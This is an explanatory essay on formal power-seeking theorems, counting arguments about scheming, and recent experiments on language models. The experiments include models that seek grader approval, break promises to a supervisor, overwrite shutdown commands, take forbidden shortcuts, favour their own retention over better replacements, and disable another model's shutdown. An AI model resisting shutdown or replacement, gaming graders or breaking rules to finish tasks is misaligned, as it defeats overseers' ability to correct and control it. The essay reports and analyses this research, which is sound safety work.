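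In a follow-up essay, Turner answered that the term covers two kinds of behaviour. In the first, a model finds an unintended way to satisfy the specification, such as writing expected results into its program. In the second, a model pursues the reward signal itself, such as by overwriting its reward function to give itself the highest possible number. The original essay had predicted that this second kind would not happen, and its prediction did not cover the first. Turner cited an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model gradually into tampering with its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

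Tampering was rare in that setting, but the low rate is weaker evidence about motives, because a model that wanted high scores might try to get them in ordinary ways. Turner acknowledged that different motives can produce the same behaviour and that nobody knew how to test for motives reliably. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" might be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well.

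Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, published a test for this in July 2026. They train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the other copy learns the reverse. If both copies write code in the style they were taught the grader prefers, the model's beliefs about the grader are affecting what it does. If the two preferences didn't conflict, a model might adopt the grader's style simply because it inferred that users would like it too.

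Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models, each trained to please a different target: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, except that the model trained to please the user slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that model rather than to the test, which is plausible because the model they started from already favoured the grader.

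They then examined four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose from the early snapshots to the late ones. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the later snapshots had not simply become more responsive to anything they read in the documents. But the evidence of a rise was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

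In another experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but its task turned out to require that tool. The invented documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
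| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents, so the drop to 9% is the striking change. It usually kept its promise after reading documents that said the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

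Training a model to cheat on tests seems to strengthen its tendency to follow the grader's preferences. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred way of building lists in code by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to reward-hack shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the average shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the version trained to reward-hack.

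Højmark and colleagues also review evidence from inside other models. During the training of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders became more common. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it received less reward. Thinking about the grader was therefore helping the model score well, so a policy-gradient update would strengthen such thinking.

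The o3 results don't meet the standard Turner set in the follow-up essay. Turner predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce a system that both reliably chooses reward over completing its task and tries to influence the reward signal. The late snapshot of o3 broke its promise in order to complete the task, and it didn't tamper with the grader. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants approval for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

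But Turner's 2022 expectation was broader than this prediction. He thought intelligent agents would have only secondary, fairly weak values concerning reward. In late o3 on these tasks, beliefs about the grader outweighed what the model had learned about its developers' and users' wishes, and that influence is hard to call weak. Turner now considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. Besides the point about what models know before training, he says they may have read many stories about clever AIs chasing reward, and may come to imitate them.

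If a model does pursue its grader's approval, the reward function is again a reasonable first guess at its goal, which partly restores the premise that Turner rejected. The theorems still don't settle whether this particular goal favours avoiding shutdown. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model might, in the extreme, try to seize control of the reward process, but their experiments measured coding style, broken promises and falsified reports, not whether the models would resist shutdown.

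## Retargetability: the attempt to reach agents that are not optimal

The counting argument behind the theorems doesn't require agents that maximise reward, which were the subject of Turner's doubts. The 2021 proofs swap the rewards of two states and rely on the agent's choice changing to match. An optimal agent changes its choice this way, and so does an agent that always seeks the lowest reward. Even if Pac-Man seeks the ending with the lowest reward, that ending is immediate death under only a minority of reward assignments.

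In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, a co-author of the first paper, identify retargetability as the property that matters. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing one of its parameters, such as its goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

### The definition and the main theorem

Let f(X | θ) be the probability that a procedure with parameter θ (theta) chooses an outcome in the set X. Suppose Pac-Man can end up in one of three ways: killed by a ghost at once, eating a cherry, or eating an apple. Let A contain only the death, and let B contain the two fruits. The procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if, for every θ, we can find n shuffles φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions. For every version of θ that makes A more likely than B:

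1. Each shuffle reverses the preference, so that f(A | φᵢ·θ) < f(B | φᵢ·θ).
2. Each shuffled parameter is one that the modeller allows.
3. Different shuffles always produce different parameters, even when they start from different versions of θ.

The main theorem states that in the orbit of any θ (all its allowed shuffled versions),

number of versions favouring B ≥ n × number of versions favouring A.

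The proof uses the same counting argument that gave the fraction n/(n + 1) for optimal agents, and the third condition ensures that we never count a version twice. With two fruits and one ghost, B wins in at least two-thirds of the untied versions.

The parameter need not be a goal. Suppose Pac-Man reads a number from 1 to 6 and lets the ghost kill him only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any of the other five saves him, so the procedure is 5-retargetable. A procedure that chooses death whatever the parameter is not retargetable, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

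### Agents that choose imperfectly

Turner and Tadepalli show that several familiar models of imperfect choice are retargetable:

- **Sampling plans:** the agent draws k options at random and takes the best of them.
- **Boltzmann-rational choice:** the agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the option's value and T, the "temperature", sets how erratic the agent is.
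- **Satisficing:** the agent chooses at random among all options whose value reaches a threshold.
- **Quantilizing:** the agent ranks the options and chooses at random from the top fraction, such as the best 10%.

The table shows the probability that Pac-Man survives when the agent is Boltzmann-rational and the game's three endings have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six orders, two for each value that death can have.

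| Temperature | Death is worth 10 | Death is worth 5 | Death is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 49% | 69% | 81% |
| 20 | 58% | 67% | 75% |

At a temperature of 1, the agent is nearly optimal, and survival is more likely than not in four of the six orders. At 20, the values barely affect its choice, and survival is more likely than not in all six. Each row averages exactly two-thirds. The same is true of any procedure that always picks one of the three endings based only on their values, because it must pick each ending equally often over all six orders. The agent therefore tends to survive because there are two fruits and one ghost, regardless of how well it chooses.

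A satisficer with a threshold of 3 shows why ties matter. If death is worth 10 or 5, exactly one fruit also meets the threshold, so the agent survives half the time. If death is worth 0, the agent always survives. Of the six orders, two favour survival, four are ties, and none favours death.

The general result covers every procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, including an agent that accepts only plans with an expected utility of exactly 1. In a forum post about satisficers that preceded the paper, Turner concluded that no scheme of this kind avoids the tendency to seek power. People had hoped to make an AI safer by asking for at least 100 paperclips instead of as many as possible. Turner answered that most outcomes with 100 paperclips may also require the AI to gain power first. In his view, such agents are dangerous because they are easy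 to aim at the wrong thing, and maximising too hard is only part of the problem.

This conclusion depends on how Turner defines the procedures. His satisficer chooses at random among all acceptable outcomes, however elaborate. A satisficer that considered simple plans first and stopped at the first acceptable one might buy the 100 paperclips in a shop.

The result for quantilizers has a similar gap. It assumes that the agent starts from a uniform distribution over options, but a designer could start from one based on what people usually do. Suppose that distribution gives accepting shutdown a probability of 98% and each of two alternatives 1%, and the agent draws from the top 10% of the distribution, ranked by value. Even if shutdown is the worst option, the alternatives fill only 2 of those 10 percentage points, so the agent accepts shutdown 80% of the time. Shuffling the values therefore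 can't make it favour the alternatives. Turner made the same point about imitation, which is hard to redirect because it favours whatever people already do.

All these procedures also choose among *outcomes* and then bring about the one they chose. An agent that presses buttons at random in Pac-Man soon dies, but one that picks a final screen at random and steers towards it usually has to survive the first level. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. Their agents may choose badly, but they still need the skill to reach the outcome they choose. Turner suggested that a less able agent could choose among only the outcomes it knows how to reach. The theorem then applies if the outcomes it could reach with more power still include copies of those it could reach without it.

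### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli analyse Montezuma's Revenge to see what this implies for agents that learn. In this Atari game, the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is hard for learning programs because rewards are rare.

The analysis begins with the opening move, when the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Each move always brings the same reward. A simple learner tries moves for 100 rounds, usually repeating the best one so far and occasionally trying another. If it experiments in 20% of rounds, it finds the best move with probability at least 99.4%. Swapping the reward for "down" with that of any other move redirects the learner, so it is 4-retargetable away from "down". For at least four-fifths of the ways to assign the rewards without ties, it learns to prefer one of the other four moves.

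Now suppose going down the ladder is the only move that doesn't kill the player. A learner whose rewards depend on the move itself will still usually learn one of the fatal moves. If the rewards depend on where the player ends up, most versions of the learner favour going down the ladder, because a player who survives can reach more places. The same theorem therefore predicts opposite behaviour in the same room, depending on whether the parameter assigns values to moves or to places. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this, and regard procedures that can be redirected only among actions as less worrying but also less useful.

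They next consider an agent that maximises the reward for whatever is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens require leaving the first room than staying in it. If there are n times as many, at least n/(n + 1) of the untied reward functions make the agent leave. But finding the best screen would take an exhaustive search, which no practical agent performs.

The last case is closer to real training. Four numbers, one for each kind of item, determine the reward the player gets at the end of a game for the items it is carrying. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never reaches the key in the first room, so changing the four numbers can't affect what it learns or redirect it out of the room.

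Turner and Tadepalli then imagine a better algorithm that can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. They argue that if it stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values would make it leave to get the sword. But they also let the agent finish with both items. Since every item has a positive value, both together are worth more than the key alone, and an agent that finds the best result leaves the room without any swap. The swap changes what this agent does only if it must choose between the two items. It would then stay if the key were worth 5 and the sword 2, and leave if those values were reversed.

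Turner and Tadepalli did not train any agents. They inferred DQN's failure from its published score of zero, and wrote that Go-Explore, an algorithm that had recently solved the game, is "probably" good enough at exploring to be highly retargetable. Their argument shows only that if an algorithm explores well enough to find the best-scoring items, and the values of those items can redirect it, then most values will make it leave the room. For learned behaviour, this condition brings back much of the optimality assumption they set out to remove.

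They speculated that more impressive learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since a useful algorithm can learn many different tasks. They thought agents in 2022 were harmless in this respect only because those agents couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. Turner proposed testing part of this in Minecraft by rewarding agents for reaching different places on the map. Weak agents should stay near the start whatever the reward, while strong ones should usually begin by finding a fast way to travel, such as taming a horse. The experiment would measure how far the reward can redirect training, but taming horses is quite different from seeking power over people.

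### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar, researchers at DeepMind, apply the 2022 theorem to a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation. They represent goals as reward functions. A goal belongs to the training-compatible set if the agent's learned action is the best one under that goal in every state it visited during training. The rewards of states it never visited can vary, and the proof shuffles those rewards.

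In the new situation, the agent can shut down or do something else. Shutting down leads to a terminal state that pays its reward once. (In the 2021 theorems, a terminal state pays at every step.) If the agent continues, it can reach recurrent states, meaning states to which it can keep returning and which therefore pay repeatedly. The proof then works as follows:

1. Suppose that shutting down is optimal under some compatible goal. Its single payment is then at least as large as the total from any recurrent state.
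2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a recurrent state. The larger reward now arrives repeatedly, so shutting down is no longer optimal.
3. The agent visited neither state during training, so the new goal still fits everything it did there.
4. Each recurrent state gives a different new goal. With n such states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals.

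Suppose a cleaning robot arrives in a new building with an off switch and four rooms, each one step away. The switch gives its reward once, while a room gives its reward at every step, and the robot can stay there forever. At a discount rate of 0.9, staying in a room is worth ten times its reward. If one of the five places has a reward of 20 and the others have 1, shutting down is best only when the 20 is on the switch, because staying in a room is then worth only 10. The robot therefore keeps running in four of the five possible arrangements. If the largest reward is 5 instead of 20, it keeps running in all five.

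A recurrent state counts towards n only if its discounted number of visits exceeds 1. At a discount rate of 0.9, a room where the robot can stay counts if the robot can reach it within 22 steps. At 0.99 the limit is 459 steps, so n usually grows as the agent gives more weight to the future.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax. Some of them matter a great deal:

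| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal | It may follow rules about actions and have no goal to shuffle |
| Training picks a compatible goal at random | Training may favour goals that accept shutdown |
| The agent can't get back to any training state | Training fixes some of the rewards that matter after the choice |
| No reward is negative | Shutting down may be best because it stops the losses |
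| The discount rate is high | One payment now may outweigh many later ones |
| There are finitely many states and actions | The proof doesn't apply |

The condition on negative rewards excludes a common way to train agents. To make a robot work quickly, a developer might deduct 1 point for every step. If every state in the new building also carries a 1-point penalty, the robot loses 1 point in total by shutting down and 10 by continuing, at a discount rate of 0.9, so every version favours shutdown.

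The third step of the proof also needs a condition that is missing from the list: the agent must not be able to walk from a training state into the new building. If it could, a very large reward there would have made its behaviour in training a mistake, and the swapped goal would no longer be compatible. The condition is met if the two environments are fully separate, as when developers train a robot in one building and then carry it to another.

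The proof also treats the reward for each new state as unrelated to what the agent learned. But Krakovna and Kramar describe a goal as a set of features that the agent likes or dislikes. An agent that has learned to want coins in a video game already prefers some states in new levels to others, and shuffling the rewards among unfamiliar states would remove that preference. There is a separate dispute about counting arguments, over whether random selection is a fair model of how training generalises.

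Krakovna and Kramar drop the assumption that the agent pursues its training reward, but they still assume that it acts optimally for the goal it has learned. The 2022 paper relaxes the assumption of optimality. None of the theorems discussed here relaxes both assumptions for a realistic learning process. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that because these results rest on substantial assumptions about goals or environments, they give only limited support to Bostrom's claim, which was meant to hold across a wide range of both.

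### A claim about many agents or about one?

The word "tend" in the title of the 2022 paper refers to a count over parameter settings. In the training example, retargetability is a property of the learning process, and seeking power is a property of the policies it produces. If we fix the reward function, we can't conclude anything definite about the resulting agent from the theorem.

markov (2023), in *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, announced a set of short explainers, including one by Jannes Elstner on the power-seeking theorems. In the comments, a reader called CarolusRenniusVitellius objected that the theorems describe something like an ensemble of agents. If we draw a parameter at random, the resulting agent will probably seek power. But developers don't draw parameters at random. When they train a language model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, the purpose is to concentrate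 on the small share of possible parameters that people like.

The commenter's example is a game that lasts up to a million steps and gives a reward for quitting at one particular step. At step 436, more than 99.9% of the possible reward functions favour playing on. A developer can still train an agent to quit at that step simply by rewarding it for doing so.

Elstner at first thought the commenter had misdescribed the theorems, partly because the two used the word "agent" differently. For the commenter, a new reward function meant a new agent, while Elstner saw the reward function as an input to the training procedure. Once they had sorted this out, Elstner accepted the objection as far as Turner's work was concerned. The objection is correct, and retargetability strengthens it somewhat, because if developers can easily redirect a process towards power, they can often redirect it away from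 power too. The theorems would still matter if developers directed the process badly, since more of the possible mistakes would lead towards power than away from it.

The commenter conceded that Krakovna and Kramar come closer to a claim about a particular agent. In their model, the developers choose the reward function, and the agent's goal is random only where training has not determined it. A developer can't remove that uncertainty by specifying the reward more carefully in situations the agent has already seen. The result is still a probability over goals the agent might have learned, but that is the right kind of claim for someone who has one trained agent and doesn't know its goal.

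The commenter still thought that the result depended on how many terminal and recurrent states the modeller includes, and suspected that adding terminal states would weaken it even if the agent couldn't reach them. Unreachable states make no difference, because the proof never uses their rewards. Reachable states can make a difference, depending on the kind of goal. Suppose the robot has 1,000 ways to shut down and one room to stay in. If just one of these 1,001 outcomes has a reward, shutting down is best in 1,000 of the 1,001 possible cases. But if the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the discount rate is 0.9, staying in the room is best about 90% of the time, because its reward arrives repeatedly.

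Thorstad expects many objections to the 2021 paper to apply to both follow-ups, since they build on the same model.

### Why Turner hesitated to publicise the sequel

When Turner announced the 2022 paper on the forum, he judged it better than the first paper for explaining concerns about power-seeking to other machine-learning researchers. It isolates the mechanism behind the earlier results and relies less on the idea that a trained agent wants reward. He had revised it after changing his mind about that idea.

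Turner had nevertheless been reluctant to post about it, because he had come to think that the usual worries about agents that maximise utility were subtly misguided, and he feared that another theorem in the same terms would reinforce them. By then he was more excited about shard theory, which treats an agent's values as many separate influences that training strengthens in particular contexts. He still thought the results were informative about agents that choose a plan by how many diamonds or paperclips it will produce.

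## Counting possible goals and predicting what training produces

Each power-seeking theorem counts shuffled reward functions, settings of a parameter, or goals that fit what an agent did in training. Using such a count to make a forecast about a real AI system takes another step, which forum writers call a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a LessWrong post, gives the general form: we are drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. Applied to power, the argument is that most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, so training will probably produce an AI with such a goal.

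The main dispute about this reasoning began with a related claim about scheming. A schemer is an AI that behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. In a report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had set out the argument that training should tend to produce a schemer because there are "more" possible schemers than non-schemers. According to this argument, a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while almost any long-term goal would give a schemer a reason to behave well for now. Carlsmith preferred a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways for training to end in a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight.

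### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with an argument of the same form that has a false conclusion. A neural network overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. To generalise, it has to compute one of a fairly small set of functions, whereas a network that overfits can do almost anything on the examples it hasn't seen. There are far more ways to overfit, so by this argument training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

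Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. The number of ways to assign an answer to every problem has about 430 million digits. Requiring correct answers to the 992 problems in the training set shortens that number by only about 4,267 digits.

A function drawn at random from those that remain would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new problem right, or about 5,000 correct answers out of nearly 100 million. The share of functions that get more than half of the new problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. Yet networks trained on this task generalise to new problems.

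Belrose and Pope use an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent functions that overfit, even though ordinary training avoids them. Goldstein's team deliberately trained networks to do badly on examples outside the training set. These networks were almost perfect on the training set and no better than chance on other examples. Many of them were also close, in the space of possible weights, to the networks that ordinary training finds. Larger networks can represent even more overfitting functions, but they usually generalise better.

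The overfitting example defeats the inference from "most functions that fit the training data have property X" to "training will probably produce a function with property X". Most functions that fit the training data overfit, but training usually doesn't produce one that does. The example doesn't show that training avoids schemers, since training might favour them for some other reason. After also rejecting arguments that schemers are simpler, Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The overfitting example can't support such a low figure, because showing that one argument for scheming fails is not evidence that scheming is unlikely.

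It also doesn't show that training tends to produce the goals people intend. The game-playing agent that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin had generalised, but in the wrong way. A reader of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* commented that the agent learned to collect the coin once the researchers moved it in a couple of percent of the training episodes. An astronomical number of stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes. Training apparently tends to produce simple rules, and whether the simplest one is the intended one depends on what the episodes contain.

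### What happens if the versions are not equally likely

This criticism doesn't affect the theorems, which state only what share of the versions favours an action. The problem arises when someone treats that share as a probability. Turner and colleagues applied the principle of indifference when they said what to expect of an arbitrary reward function without prior information. This principle gives every possibility the same probability when we know no reason to favour any of them.

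The principle gives different answers depending on how we describe the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle, then pick a random chord, meaning a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer depends on how we pick it:

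- If we pick its two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3.
- If we pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, the probability is 1/2.
- If we pick its midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

The word "random" doesn't specify which method to use. The theorems have the same difficulty, because a modeller can change the share of reward functions that favour staying on by splitting one state into two or adding a log of past actions.

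Unequal weights can change the prediction a lot. In the cleaning robot example, one version of the rewards favours shutting down and four favour staying on. If all five are equally likely, the robot has an 80% chance of staying on. If training is 36 times as likely to produce the first version as any one of the others, that chance falls to 10%.

More generally, suppose we can match each version that favours shutdown with n versions that favour staying on, with no overlap between the matches. Suppose also that no version favouring shutdown is more than k times as likely as any of its matches. Then, leaving ties aside,

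probability of staying on ≥ n/(n + k).

With n = 1,000 and k = 36, this is about 96.5%, so a large enough majority can outweigh a moderate bias in training. But the addition example shows that the bias can be enormous. Training reliably finds functions that generalise, even though the functions that don't generalise outnumber them by a factor too large to compute. We can therefore conclude little from a large n until we have some idea of k.

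This objection applies most directly to Krakovna and Kramar, who count the goals that fit an agent's training and assume training picks one of them at random. Belrose and Pope's example counts the functions that fit 992 addition problems, and the same assumption fails badly there. The 2021 theorems count reward functions, which people write, so experiments on how networks generalise don't tell us how unevenly those reward functions are weighted.

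Counting arguments still have defenders. One reader of the 2026 post argued that the choice of description hardly matters, because goals friendly to people take up a tiny share of almost any space of possible minds unless we build in a lot of specific information. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied that only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs quite easily. The author thought that counts provide some evidence, but less of it the further they are from how developers train AI systems.

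That seems a better position than Belrose and Pope's flat rejection. If we knew nothing about how a system came to have its goal, a count of possible goals might be our only evidence. We know a good deal about how developers train AI systems, though not enough to predict what goals those systems will have.

### Turner's essay of March 2024

A week after Belrose and Pope published their post, Turner (2024) applied the criticism to his own work in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He blamed the idea, which he found in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward.

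He makes a separate complaint about counting in a footnote, where he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and names his two papers from 2021 and 2022 as examples.

The argument for power-seeking uses both optimisation and counting, though one reader was confused because power-seeking seemed to come only from optimisation. If we know an agent's goal and the agent pursues it optimally, we can work out without counting whether it will avoid shutdown. We need counting when we don't know the goal and want to say how likely it is to favour staying on. Turner's word "irrelevant" is fair for this second case but too strong for the first, because the theorems' model of an optimal agent still helps when we know a system's goal.

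The essay makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. It concerns models pretrained to predict huge amounts of text, then lightly fine-tuned on people's ratings of their answers. Turner argued that counting arguments provide almost no evidence that scaling up this recipe will eventually produce schemers. He said he was not arguing that alignment is easy, and he explicitly excluded systems deliberately trained to be autonomous agents. He also remained worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. He supported testing models for scheming and thought it reasonable to require decisive countermeasures if anyone observes an AI seeking power autonomously.

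In the comments, a reader asked about AIs that reason at length and spend a very long time in reinforcement learning that rewards results, until they learn to pursue outcomes in many kinds of situations. Turner agreed that training AIs this way "could be a very bad idea". He wrote that training for agency might well produce it, and that the agency might be broad in scope. He still didn't think it was obvious that such training would lead to disaster by default.

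This exception matters much more now than it did then. In March 2024, another commenter suspected that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 had received quite a lot of reinforcement learning on coding, with rewards for results. Since late 2024, long reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and the use of software tools has become a normal stage in building leading models. OpenAI's o3, which Højmark and colleagues studied, is one example. Developers rarely publish how much of a model's training is of this kind. But Turner's defence does not cover a model that has gone through a lot of it, so his essay is no reason to think such a model safe.

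Some readers also objected to Turner's claim in the essay that the probability of scheming "plummets" once we discard the counting argument. That holds only for someone whose belief rested mainly on that argument. One commenter's worry came from the intuition that scheming would help with many goals, so the essay left it almost unchanged.

### Hubinger's reply: count weights, not functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had made a counting argument for scheming in a talk, replied in the comments on Belrose and Pope's post. He agreed that nobody should count functions, but said the arguments he liked had always counted parameterizations. A parameterization is one complete setting of a network's weights, and many settings can compute the same function.

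Suppose a computer program has 20 bits of memory and has to reproduce some points that lie on a straight line. The rule for the line takes 5 bits. The other 15 can hold anything, so 2¹⁵, or 32,768, settings of the memory all compute the same line. Memorising the points one by one takes 15 bits and leaves 5 free, so each function that memorises them has only 32 settings. If there are a hundred such functions, they have 3,200 settings between them, about a tenth as many as the line. We would wrongly predict memorising if we counted functions, because those that memorise outnumber the line 100 to 1, but if we count settings we correctly predict that the program will generalise.

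Hubinger concluded that the overfitting example refutes only a badly constructed counting argument. Turner replied in a note added to his essay that he didn't see how Hubinger's arguments could have rested on such a count, because Hubinger had also said that we don't understand the space of a network's weights well enough to run one effectively.

In the comments, Turner also pointed to Hubinger's statement in the talk that there was essentially only one model of a certain perfectly aligned kind. This makes sense if we count functions, but a huge number of weight settings would compute that one function. Hubinger replied that he had been explaining the argument at a very high level.

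They also disagreed about the Solomonoff prior, a theoretical rule that gives more weight to shorter computer programs. Turner thought it was irrelevant to neural networks and supported an even weaker argument than counting functions did. Hubinger said he had used it only to show where Belrose and Pope's mathematics went wrong.

Hubinger is right that counting settings of the weights can avoid the overfitting mistake. But predicting scheming this way would require estimating how many settings produce schemers and how many don't, and neither side offered an estimate.

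Hubinger also thought that instrumental convergence provides meaningful evidence of danger and that there is a valid counting argument for it, as long as we count algorithms instead of functions. The power-seeking theorems instead count each shuffled reward function once, whether a network could represent it with a simple rule or only with a long list of exceptions.

### Testing whether language models avoid shutdown

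Researchers can also observe what trained models do. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming, cites the idea behind the 2021 theorems as the conceptual concern that such tests address. It states the idea as the claim that gaining power maximises return averaged over all possible reward functions. This is close to the definition of POWER, but no agent has to pursue an average of every possible goal. In an experiment, researchers give a model a particular task and observe whether it takes more control than it should.

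*Lessons from a Chimp* describes an experiment in which models worked through a series of maths problems and were told midway to shut themselves down. Some models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. The task came from the prompt, and shutting down would have stopped the models from finishing it, so their behaviour looks like that of Omohundro's chess robot.

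Shutdown sabotage by models may have a simpler explanation. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) says that studies of this kind reported high rates of sabotage, but that a later analysis found ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording could explain much of it. A model told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown may just be guessing which instruction matters more.

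Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their own experiment to reduce this ambiguity. They gave ten models seven office-style computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service from slowing down when its budget runs short, or finishing an analysis before the machine it runs on is switched off. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits without approval or interfering with the shutdown controls. The models could find the rules in documents on the system, and the prompt didn't suggest breaking them.

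Each task came in eight variants. In the baseline, the rules forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked. In other variants, the rules were vague, the stakes were higher, the shortcut was permitted, the official procedure was blocked, or the model was told that someone was watching. Each model attempted every variant three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the final state of the system to see whether the model had taken the shortcut, so the results don't depend on how the model explained its actions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues adjusted two results after reading the records of those runs.

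The models took the shortcut in 86 runs. The reported percentages imply this breakdown:

| Group | Runs | Shortcuts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,680 | 86 | 5.1% |
| Two Gemini models | 336 | 57 | 17.0% |
| The other eight models | 1,344 | 29 | 2.2% |
| The three tasks with the most shortcuts | 720 | 73 | 10.1% |
| The other four tasks | 960 | 13 | 1.4% |

These totals include the two variants in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so not every case was a rule violation. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate most, by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, or 33 more cases in 210 runs. Telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect.

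Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that models sometimes break instructions for instrumental reasons, that is, because it helps them finish the task. The effect of blocking the official procedure is good evidence for this. But they don't claim the models were planning against people, and they note that reward hacking or giving a task too much weight could produce similar behaviour.

The same result shows how much these models differ from the agents in the theorems. If an optimal agent's only reward came from finishing the task, it would take the shortcut whenever nothing else worked. The totals imply that the models did not take it in more than 70% of the runs where the procedure was blocked. Either they failed to find the shortcut, or something they had learned in training, such as a tendency to follow rules, outweighed the task in the prompt.

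The experiment varied the obstacles and the rules but kept one goal for each task, whereas the theorems vary the goal. Researchers could test the effect of varying the goal by giving a model the same computer system and chance to avoid shutdown each time, but changing which final outcome the prompt asks for. If the model could reach more of those outcomes by staying on than by shutting down, and it reliably did what the prompt asked, it should avoid shutdown for most of them. This would test whether the model can be redirected in the way the 2022 theorem requires, but not which goals training gives a model when the prompt supplies none.

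### Replacement, loyalty to other models and the wording of prompts

A different design tests whether a model judges its own replacement fairly. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca asked 23 models to decide on software upgrades in 1,000 generated scenarios. Each model faced the same choice twice, once as the system the upgrade would replace and once as the proposed successor. The researchers counted it as self-preservation if the model's answer depended on its role and not on which system was better.

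Most of the models did this more than 40% of the time. They invented costs of switching when they were the system in use and dismissed the same costs when they were the successor. The bias persisted even when keeping the old system created a security risk. It weakened when the models had more time to reason or when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of the same model, and strengthened when the prompt presented the two as competitors.

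These rates are much higher than those in *Instrumental Choices*, but the experiments measured different things. A model could make a biased recommendation without giving anything up or bypassing a technical control. The prompt also assigned the role, so a model might have argued for its side as a person does in a debate. If the goal is to run the best software, accepting a better replacement serves that goal. The bias is therefore a case of instrumental convergence only if the models had some other goal that staying in use would help.

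The theorems are even less useful for explaining loyalty to other models. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had a history of friendly interaction with. An agent doesn't generally keep more options open for itself by saving another model, so a preference learned from human stories about loyalty is at least as plausible an explanation.

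Researchers disagree about how much such results depend on the prompts. Fortune reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once it removed language that stressed the importance of the goal. The team added that companies almost never use such language in their own prompts. Song, one of the researchers on the loyalty experiments, told Fortune that their prompts had no such language. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues still classify those experiments as stress tests, because the situation itself pressures the model to protect its peer.

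The DeepMind result fits the theory in one respect, because a model less committed to a goal has less reason to protect its ability to pursue it. The result also suggests that most of the motive in those tests came from the prompt. If training had given the models a strong long-term goal of their own, removing a few sentences from the prompt should not have almost eliminated the behaviour, unless the models were hiding it.

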